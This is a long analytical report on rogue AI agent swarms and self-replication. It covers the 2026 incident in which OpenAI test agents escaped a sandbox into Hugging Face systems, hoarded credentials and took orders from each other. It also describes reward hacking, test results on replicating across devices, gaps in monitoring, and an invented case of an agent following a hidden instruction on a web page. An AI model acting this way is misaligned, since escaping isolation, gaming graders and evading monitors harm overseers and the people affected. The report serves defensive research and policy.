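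Sceptics also doubt that such large models could move around. Copying 1,000 GB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. That delay is no great obstacle between data centres, but it would rule out a worm like Slammer, which fitted into 404 bytes.

Using small models avoids the memory problem but sacrifices ability and speed. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes running models on cheap household devices. In one demonstration, Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that speed, an agent needs about seven hours to write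 10,000 tokens and a month to write a million. Many of the records from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long, although much of that was probably text the agents read rather than wrote.

Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a republished Reuters story, quotes Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calling the work an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". The TV boxes show that the memory limit can be worked around, which some sceptics had doubted, but not that an agent that slow could withstand defenders.

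### Whether a few servers could direct many machines

Each machine in a botnet would need only a small, ordinary program to carry out orders from a strong model running on a few servers elsewhere. The Hugging Face attack worked much like this.

Suppose that two servers hold the trillion-parameter model and together generate 5,000 tokens per second for all the agents they run, or 432 million tokens a day. If they control a million hijacked devices, that is 432 tokens, or about 300 words, per device each day. This should be plenty, because most devices would need no individual attention. Mirai controlled 600,000 devices with fixed instructions. The constraint Thickstun describes therefore limits the number of places where a strong model can run, but it hardly limits the number of machines the model can control.

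This arrangement would be hard to sustain, because defenders who found both servers could switch them off and leave a million devices without orders, as happened to the computers infected with Conficker. The swarm could prepare backup servers and have the devices pass signed commands to each other, but each backup server would need another set of expensive, unmonitored chips.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an AI swarm's need for models and computing power gives defenders a clear means of control that they have never had over botnets. A traditional botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices. If an AI swarm uses commercial models, the provider can monitor it and cut it off, while attackers who use open-weight models have to pay for the computing.

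Cost would do little to limit a swarm that runs on only a few servers. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, 16 chips would cost about $420,000 a year. By comparison, the criminals arrested over Conficker had run a $72 million scheme. Cost would matter much more if thousands of strong models had to run at once.

The provider's power to cut access is stronger in principle, but it works only if the provider notices the problem, which OpenAI failed to do during the Hugging Face attack. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on LessWrong, describes agents that could spread by copying only their instructions and software to new machines, while still calling a commercial model over the internet. Such agents would be small enough to spread quickly. The provider could stop them all by refusing their requests, but if they used many stolen accounts, it would first have to work out which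 requests were theirs.

Attackers can also avoid the provider by using open-weight models. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, has seen hackers switch to these models after running into Claude's safeguards, according to Sabin. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in April 2026 that open-weight models would take about six months to catch up with the leading models at finding bugs.

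Aguirre argues that an agent could get around the hardware problem by renting or stealing computing power. Aguirre told Ortutay that the agent would either pay the bill itself or run where "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there". From there it could hack more machines or find money, such as Bitcoin. The incidents of 2026 make part of this plausible, since agents repeatedly used credentials that people had left exposed. But Aguirre goes too far in concluding that nobody could unplug such an agent, because a cloud company can switch off any of its servers once it knows what is running there.

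### Which stages of self-replication agents have passed

Thickstun told Ortutay in September that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic with evidence that these models could replicate on other systems. Some early evidence already existed. In early 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could start a working copy of themselves. In April 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute concluded in *RepliBench* that none of five leading models posed a credible threat of self-replication. The results are compatible because the Fudan systems only had to copy themselves on a computer they could already use, whereas *RepliBench* also covered getting money, computers and a model's parameters, and continuing to run afterwards.

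Agents improved quickly after that. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether agents could break into a computer with a planted flaw and start a working model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 5% of the time in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported results for cheaper hardware, using a worm released on eight simulated Android devices. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step.

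| Stage | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Getting computers | Agents rented cloud servers (2025) | They struggled with identity checks (2025) |
| Getting a model's parameters | Agents took them from lightly protected systems (2025) | Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own (2026) |
| Breaking in and starting a model | Opus 4.6 in 81% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 33% (2026) | The best Qwen model failed in 67% (2026) |
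| Starting a model on unfamiliar hardware | A 9-billion-parameter model on eight of nine types (2026) | The same model on the ninth |
| Spreading from device to device | GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials (2026) | Smaller models made mistakes when combining the steps |
| Staying in operation | None | Agents struggled to set up lasting copies (2025) |

The 81% applies only to break-ins by Opus 4.6, which had no access to its own parameters and set up Alibaba's open-weight Qwen instead. The next break-in would depend on Qwen, which succeeded in 6–33% of attempts when it copied itself, depending on the version. Under the rule from *Mind Viruses*, the number of copies grows only if each copy attacks, on average, more than three machines at a 33% success rate, or at least 17 at 6%. A copy could find that many targets on a network full of weak machines, but each failed attempt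 gives someone a chance to notice it.

The targets were also easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* cites an expert's objection that Palisade had planted the flaws for the agents to find. Nolan reports a similar criticism of the Anthropic test from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the software project Rocky Linux, who wrote that it "was engineered to succeed". The researchers used their own software to launch the agents and instructed them to spread, and the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman accept part of this criticism, calling their results an upper bound and writing that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

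How much the missing password matters depends on the target. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI find that the hardest part of making a destructive worm is developing an exploit that works against widely used software without any action by the user. Experts they surveyed considered this much harder than the remaining work, often by a factor of ten or more. The Anthropic test skipped that stage. Mirai, however, needed only default passwords, so a target with no password is a fair approximation of many cheap cameras and TV boxes, though a poor one of a data centre.

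Most of these tests measured only whether agents could copy themselves when told to. The Fudan researchers reported cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instructions, but neither account of the Hugging Face attack describes any agent trying to copy itself.

Zhou and Freeman expect a small-model worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. At three days per doubling, it would take 60 days to grow from one device to a million. Defenders had less time than that against Mirai. They had far more against Conficker and still failed to remove it. A worm made of AI agents would have an advantage over both because it could change its methods as it spread. When small models in the tests left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model on a device rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

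Reuters reported that this ability to improvise troubled Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver. Li said that although the tests took place under controlled conditions, an AI worm that needed no central service might be difficult to contain.

### The steps still missing

Notch complained to Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots "if you don't have to show your predicates". That is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, which moves from an attack on one company to the whole internet in two sentences.

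Zhou and Freeman filled in some of the steps a month after the essay. Their worm would be hard to shut down because it would run on many cheap devices with no central point, but its models would be small and slow. The swarm in Amodei's forecast is more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face, so it would probably need models that run only on a limited number of powerful servers, which people can find and switch off. The forecast requires a botnet as capable as the strong models and as hard to remove as the small ones, and no test has come close to combining the two.

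This could change in two ways. First, small models could become good enough to do the work themselves. Zhou and Freeman estimate from past progress that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026. Second, they suggest that a worm could start on cheap devices and then break into data centres to use their powerful hardware. This would again depend on finding exploits, because data centres are left unsecured less often than TV boxes.

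AI agents also lack a motive for taking over the internet. The ones that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which didn't require control of the entire internet. But some of them also collected credentials they had no clear use for, so a swarm with a longer and harder task could conceivably keep collecting computers. People could supply a motive more easily. Aguirre told Ortutay that an AI system might have no clear reason to hack a hospital, but that a criminal seeking a ransom or a hostile government would. The swarm might then be perfectly aligned with its owner, and the forecast would come true for a different reason from the one Amodei gave.

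Defenders would also respond. Ortutay points out that a company like Google could strengthen its security against such attacks, while schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to update their software. That suggests a botnet would quickly lose well-maintained networks but stay in badly maintained ones for a long time, which would be expensive but would fall short of taking over the entire internet.

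### Surveys, panels and METR's review

Surveys give some idea of how widely experts share these worries, but few of their questions are close to Amodei's. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%. The wording evidently affected the answers, because researchers who were asked about the same outcome from future AI advances in general gave a median of only 5%, even though loss of control is just one of the ways it could happen.

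Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the source of the disagreement. They fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people might be unable to control. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried experts also tended to know least about such arguments. They may be less worried because they haven't considered the arguments, or they may have ignored the literature because they found it unconvincing from the start.

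Halstead and Righetti's survey, conducted between July 2025 and January 2026, is closer to the subject of botnets. They asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about worms that people release with AI's help. The answers are therefore relevant to damage but hardly at all to rogue agents. Halstead and Righetti asked the panel to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of exploit within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage over the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

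Amodei's "hundreds of billions" looks high against those numbers, but not absurd. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 worm that was probably the most expensive cyberattack ever, caused around $10 billion in damage. They think a worst-case version could have caused about $100 billion. Amodei's figure is several times their worst case for a worm that could not adapt.

The panel's median expert expected AI to give hackers that much help in 2031, and its median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative because Anthropic's Mythos models became much better at developing exploits in 2026. Only 17 to 21 people answered in each round, so the panel is a weak guide to exact numbers. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss Amodei's date merely because it seems early.

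METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, deals with current models. The report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, and METR reviewed the part about misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

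METR's judgement and Amodei's forecast could both be right, with the risk low in July 2026 and a dangerous swarm possible a year later. If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk will rise as models improve, unless safeguards and training improve as well. However, METR was judging Anthropic's models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

### Expertise and commercial interest

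Amodei can see unreleased models and how fast they are improving, which most of the critics cannot, but he also runs a company that sells AI. Platformer notes that critics often treat AI companies' warnings about their own products as a strange form of marketing, since a model that could take over the internet would be impressive. Rules that slowed the whole industry could also protect a leading company from its rivals. But Amodei's forecast includes a date, so it will embarrass him if it proves wrong, and a slowdown would restrict Anthropic too.

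The security specialists know much more about how attackers get into networks and how defenders remove them. They also have products to sell, but this doesn't explain which side they take, because Madduluri and Nelson, who warned of serious damage, and Dhamani and Notch, who doubted a takeover, all work for companies that sell software or services to defend against attacks. Most of them spoke before the October tests, and their objections about hardware are weaker now.

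Even METR has something at stake. Amodei names it as an example of the outside evaluators that AI companies should let in, and it needs the companies' cooperation to do this work. It had already assessed the risk of rogue agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Depending on the companies for access gives METR a reason to be polite, which makes its harsh criticism of Anthropic's report more credible.

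The critics have the stronger argument so far on the technical obstacles, because they can point to how botnets have actually worked. Amodei's inside view deserves some weight on timing, especially after forecasters underestimated the progress of 2026. Reuters quoted Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Outsiders can learn more before September 2027. Anyone with the hardware can download the small open-weight models of early 2027 and check whether they match GLM-5.2, as Zhou and Freeman predicted.

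## Precautions inside AI companies

A developer has more control over an agent before it reaches a shared network than anyone has afterwards. The developer chooses what to reward in training, which computers the agent can reach and who monitors it. Several of these choices went wrong together before the attack on Hugging Face, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced changes meant to correct them.

| What went wrong | OpenAI's change | Progress by late August 2026 |
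|---|---|---|
| Agents kept trying to solve impossible tasks | Rewards for stopping safely | In development |
| Agents took orders from each other | Exercises in distrusting unauthorised instructions | In development |
| A shared service gave agents a route to the internet | Separate machines and extra layers of network limits | Partly in place |
| No monitor covered the agents' reasoning | Monitoring whenever the strongest models use tools in training or tests | Required |
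| Staff let a suspicious test continue | A pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In force for the most severe alerts |

OpenAI's technical report lists many items under "Changes made", but some are tools that the company "is developing", so the list includes unfinished work.

### Training agents to stop

On 8 May 2026, two months before the attack, an agent in training at OpenAI had to fill in a spreadsheet from several files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible, because the agent had no internet access and could not open the files. After searching for a solution for a long time, it tried to break into an internal software service, one of the few tools it could reach.

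OpenAI now wants to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In a simplified model, an agent gets 1 point for solving a task, s points for stopping honestly and nothing for failing. If it has learned to maximise its average score, it should stop whenever its chance of solving the task is below s. When s is 0, the agent never gains by stopping, even if the task is hopeless. Raising s to 0.3 gives it a reason to stop on hopeless tasks, but it would also give up on hard tasks that it had a one-in-four chance of solving.

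The same model applies to cheating. If a forbidden shortcut has a chance c of earning the point, cheating earns more on average than stopping whenever c is greater than s, the reward for stopping. Rewarding agents for stopping therefore does little unless the grader also catches most of the cheating, which OpenAI's graders sometimes failed to do. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a reward. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that check how an agent finished a task, but it says users often want clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones to forbid.

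Rewarding agents for stopping only when a task really is broken would reduce the loss of persistence. Developers would then have to know which tasks are broken, and nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks are impossible. They could break some training tasks on purpose, so that they know which ones those are. The attack is good evidence that agents need a way out of impossible tasks, but the claim that this training will provide one rests only on reasoning so far, since OpenAI gave no results for it in August.

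Training also has to stop rewarding unapproved cooperation. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes left notes on shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and that other agents had found the notes and started to reply. Training then reinforced the habit. The new exercises are meant to teach models to distrust instructions from unverified sources, such as the "GO" message that one agent took for permission in July. The evidence again comes from the incident and from OpenAI's training records, and no experiment has confirmed it. The exercises could do considerable harm if models learn to distrust every other agent, because OpenAI also sells products in which agents share work.

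An easier precaution is to give agents better instructions. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary tests, running the model with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

A hundredfold reduction is a large effect for very little money, but it is less reassuring for a large group of agents. If 2,000 of 10,000 agents would have broken out under the old instructions, 20 still would under the new ones, and in July a single agent found the way into Hugging Face's files before hundreds of others followed. Restraining instructions also defeat the purpose of tests that measure the most a model can do, so companies that want to run such tests have to rely more on isolation.

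### Isolation, monitoring and the decision to stop

OpenAI had blocked its test agents' direct access to the internet, but they reached it through a service that was connected. The company has since restricted outside connections and begun to put independent barriers around risky work. How much these barriers help depends on whether they fail independently. Two barriers that each fail 5% of the time will both fail 0.25% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 5% of the time if they always fail together because one shared service offers a way around both.

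The incident is a strong argument for better isolation, because the attack showed that a developer can't count on having repaired every flaw in a single barrier. Better isolation also slows research. In late August, some of OpenAI's research was "slowly resuming" under the new rules, while other work was waiting for further upgrades.

Monitoring addresses a different failure, that nobody was watching. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in training and tests whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that the current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack. A fairer test would use an incident the monitors' designers had never seen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI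 monitoring system* that outside evaluators still found gaps in the company's monitoring in October. OpenAI says it is using much more computing power for monitoring but gives no figure.

Someone must also be obliged to act on an alarm. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert and advised that the test could continue. Under the new rule, they must pause the work unless they can show that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and gives them another 30 to decide. Pausing within an hour would have made a difference in July, when the agents took many hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. False alarms will sometimes interrupt expensive work. The company is also deciding who may approve a restart. Such a rule would have been useful before OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July.

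Teams of agents also need one member responsible for safety. Naming an agent as safety lead takes little more than an extra instruction, and it helped a lot in the sepsis experiment but hardly at all on the news task.

OpenAI also slowed down. It paused one stage of training for the models it meant to release next, moved staff to security and safety, and on 26 August was still holding back its largest planned training run. Earlier that month, it had said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The delay to Astra lasted a few months at most, since outside researchers have already tested it. OpenAI called the cost of the pause significant. A pause gives staff time to finish the other repairs before the next model tests those repairs, but it doesn't make a model safer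 by itself.

### Testing groups as well as single models

A company could make all these changes and still miss a failure that appears only when agents interact. The experiments on teams are the best evidence for testing groups directly, because teams of the same model could do well on one task and badly on another.

Even tests of one agent can mislead if they leave out the software that runs it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a weaker model with better software around it could outperform a stronger one. She added that testing complete agents was still expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testing groups of agents costs much more, as the billions of tokens used for *Worse Together* suggest.

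The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has a method for companies that control all the agents in a system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They ask companies to begin by working out which of six failures their system could suffer:

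- One agent's mistake spreads to others and grows.
- Messages between agents lose or distort information.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents go along with each other's errors.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants.
- Each agent pursues a sensible aim of its own, and the joint result is bad.

The company then tests for these failures in stages, starting in simulation and moving to settings where a mistake could do real harm. It compares the group with a suitable baseline, studies records of what the agents did, and has people try to make the system fail. Reid and colleagues want several kinds of evidence because they don't think any one kind is reliable enough alone.

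One of their examples is a company where a personnel agent processes new employees, an IT agent gives them computer access and a finance agent sets up their pay. The details of the following test are invented. In a simulation, the company creates fictitious recruits and deliberately has the personnel agent record a three-month contractor as a permanent manager, to see whether either of the other agents questions the entry. If both accept it, the contractor gets a manager's access and salary, even though the IT and finance agents followed their instructions correctly.

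Once the company has fixed this, it has the agents decide how they would process real recruits while staff do the actual work, and compares the two sets of decisions. Next, the agents handle a few real cases, with a person approving every payment and grant of access. The company lets them work more freely only after this stage, and it keeps checking their records.

Suppose that 300 simulated recruits pass through without a serious error. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

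0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. It would need about 300,000 clean runs to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. A practical number of tests can find common failures, but it can't rule out rare disasters. Even the 1% figure holds only if the simulated recruits resemble real ones, which is why Reid and colleagues emphasize whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

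The method is reasoned guidance, and Reid and colleagues say the field is new and has no established standards. They focus more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones, and they leave out agents with different owners. OpenAI controlled every agent in its July test but did not think of them as a group. Developers should therefore also test agents that are never supposed to interact, for example by leaving a harmless shared folder within their reach and seeing whether they use it. The experiment with the shared scratch space did almost exactly this with only four agents.

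### Outside evaluators with access like an employee's

Companies have so far run most of these checks on themselves. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and called on its competitors to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would also give outside evaluators access.

Amodei describes the evaluators' job as verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and examining both its training methods and its finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, so a test before release would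 not have covered it. But some OpenAI employees saw the message board in May, and the company still failed to stop the attack. To stop it, evaluators with an employee's access would have had to see the board too and get someone to act on it.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in keeping the promise. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand redactions in predefined categories, such as customer data and model designs, and it decides what falls into them. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під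 капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

Redactions made one early assessment hard for others to verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December. She declined to provide the missing material and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

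The assessment is an imperfect test of the new arrangement, because it began a month before Amodei's promise and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. It does show that readers may have to take an evaluator's conclusions on trust. The effort was also small for such a large question, since METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

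OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Their work is more limited. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can access only what that work requires, but it may tell the public about those limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

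Many safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot does not provide employee-level access, but welcomes it and considers the four assessors credible. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. That may be true, since the accord commits companies to less than Altman offered. By early December, Anthropic had started to carry out its promise and OpenAI had started a smaller programme of fixed-term studies.

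Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that even full access would be enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them. METR's severe review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that these ties have not stopped it from criticizing the company. Gyges's argument about power is stronger. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but it could end METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

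Funding evaluators is another problem. METR took no payment for its assessment, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, and Amodei also wants legislation to cover them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

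### Whether to run unsupervised agents at all

Newport would end long unsupervised runs and have people work with models in conversation instead, which would remove the need for many of these precautions. He points out that most other kinds of AI system are predictable, and thinks companies run agents unsupervised mainly to rank higher on hacking tests.

OpenAI says it runs these tests because it has to know what its models can do in order to choose safeguards. This is a reasonable argument for testing, since a supervised test measures what a specialist and a model can do together, but a criminal could leave a swarm of agents running unsupervised overnight. OpenAI's reason doesn't explain why it had to run so many agents for so long with so few safeguards.

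One of Newport's readers objected more broadly that supervised tools can't do the same work. The reader wrote that having a person approve each step "doesn't scale", and that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are not transforming software development. A rough calculation supports the point about scale. If 10,000 agents each take 1,000 steps and a person spends ten seconds approving each step, the approvals take almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Many of the approvals would also be worthless, because ten seconds is too short to understand a complicated command.

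The calculation is a weaker objection to a milder version of Newport's proposal. People could approve only the steps that affect systems outside the sandbox, and companies could limit how long an agent runs before someone checks its work. The link between large reasoning budgets and joining the message board suggests that shorter runs would have kept many agents out of the attack, though this evidence comes from an incident, not a controlled experiment. Shorter runs would also leave work unfinished on the long tasks for which unsupervised agents are most useful. A company could measure this tradeoff by giving the same tasks to agents with different time limits and recording how many they finish and how often they break the rules.

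## Precautions in the networks that agents share

The moderator of DseWiki could delete the pages that OpenAI's agents wrote, but could not retrain the agents, read their logs or end the test. Websites, marketplaces and cloud companies need precautions that work no matter who built the agent.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such precautions to traffic lights, which make roads safer without changing the drivers. Some of the tools it proposes trace an agent's actions to a person or company. Others shape how agents deal with each other and with websites, or help people detect and undo harm.

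In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that these shared conditions need as much investment as training well-behaved models. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and the other ten catch all the fish, so fewer captains will turn back next time. Agents that respect limits could likewise lose business to agents that don't. The argument is strong for agents that compete for customers. It applies less to the attack on Hugging Face, where no honest rival was losing out. Bariach and Law agree that training safe agents remains essential.

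### Tying an agent's actions to someone accountable

Chan and colleagues use "identity binding" to mean confirming the legal identity of a person or company, then linking it to an agent or to what the agent does. A car's number plate works similarly. Anyone can read the plate, but only certain people can look up the driver.

Each running copy of an agent would carry its own ID, because copies of the same model can serve different users. The ID could come with certificates describing, for example, the tools the agent can use or how closely a person supervises it. The agent's software would sign its messages with a secret key, and websites would check the signature with a matching public key. This would make the ID hard to forge, but a thief who copied the secret key could use the ID too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials of this kind.

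A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without examining them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This is probably because dishonest sites had more to gain from the seal.

Identity checks also threaten privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what these checks would mean for the people an agent acts for. If one agent books a doctor's appointment and then looks for a divorce lawyer, its ID could link the two requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold users' names and release them only when necessary, such as for a court case. That would hide users' identities from websites, but thieves and governments would want the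 intermediary's records. People could use a different ID for every service, but then nobody would notice an agent that misbehaves a little on each one.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without registering them all. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase or idea where the agent will read it. The company that runs the agent then searches its records for the phrase or idea to find the account. In tests on real agents, planted phrases worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. Planted ideas survived rewording, and agents that filtered them out did worse at their tasks. DseWiki's owners could have put such a phrase on a page and asked AI companies to search for it. The method depends on those companies' cooperation and fails if the agent runs on its owner's computer.

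Every identity scheme has trouble with open-weight models, because anyone who runs one privately can skip registration. Shops and banks could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, which would keep them out of much ordinary business. But an agent can hijack a camera without identifying itself. Identity checks can make fraud and careless use easier to punish, but they do little against agents that break into systems.

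### One purchase, from identity check to refund

In this invented example, a school's agent buys laptops through a system that has most of the tools Chan and colleagues propose.

1. The school registers its agent with an identity service, which confirms that the school exists and issues an ID.
2. The service adds a certificate. It states that the agent may spend up to $15,000 and that the school's bursar must approve any payment above $1,000.
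3. The agent contacts a shop through a channel reserved for agents, and the shop checks the ID and the certificate.
4. The shop's own agent offers 30 laptops for $14,000. The bursar sees the price and the seller's name, and approves.
5. A third party holds the money until the laptops arrive.
6. While comparing warranties, the school's agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and pays another seller $900 for a worthless warranty. The amount is below $1,000, so nobody has to approve it.
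7. The school's monitoring software notices the unfamiliar seller and sends the payment company an incident report with the agent's ID, its log and the address of the page.
8. The payment company reverses the $900 payment, and the identity service suspends the certificate until the school has checked the agent.

The log has to separate what the bursar authorised from what the agent decided. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for this distinction in comments to the US standards agency NIST. Without that distinction, the school could not easily show that nobody there had wanted the warranty.

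A lower approval limit would have prevented the mistake, but the bursar would receive more requests and might stop reading them. Chan and colleagues warn that people ignore alerts that come too often. Reversal also gives users less reason to supervise their agents, because they can always get their money back. If insurance left the school to pay the first $200 of any loss, the school would still have some reason to supervise its agents.

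The refund was possible because the money went through a company that could take it back. If the hidden instruction had made the agent send out pupils' medical records, no one could have recalled them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the tools for detecting and remedying harm as less mature than those for identifying agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that NIST's safety guidance leaves victims exposed.

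### Markets with gates, deposits and fees

Tomašev and colleagues, who theorize that general intelligence may arise from many agents, want those agents to trade in markets designed for safety. In a fully closed market, agents could not reach the open internet, the banking system or critical infrastructure. *Virtual Agent Economies (2025)*, an earlier paper on agent markets, accepts that a fully closed one would be useless. Tomašev and colleagues therefore prefer a partly closed market, where information enters through approved gateways and people check payments and other actions before they take effect outside the market.

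Agents could escape the market through any of the gateways that make it useful. OpenAI's test environment was also partly closed, and its agents escaped through a service that was connected to the outside. Tomašev and colleagues add that capable agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people guarding the gateways. A financial crisis could also spread from the agents' market to the ordinary economy.

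Inside the market, each agent would have a permanent ID and a reputation, and the operator would quickly block any that broke the rules. This works only if a blocked agent can't return under another name. The agents on DseWiki used 3,700 names, so a reputation system would first need the identity checks described above.

Before an agent could take on risky work, its owner would also pay a deposit and lose it if the agent did harm. Suppose that cheating gains g whether or not anyone notices, and that the operator catches it with probability q. A deposit of B removes the profit when

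qB ≥ g, which means B ≥ g/q.

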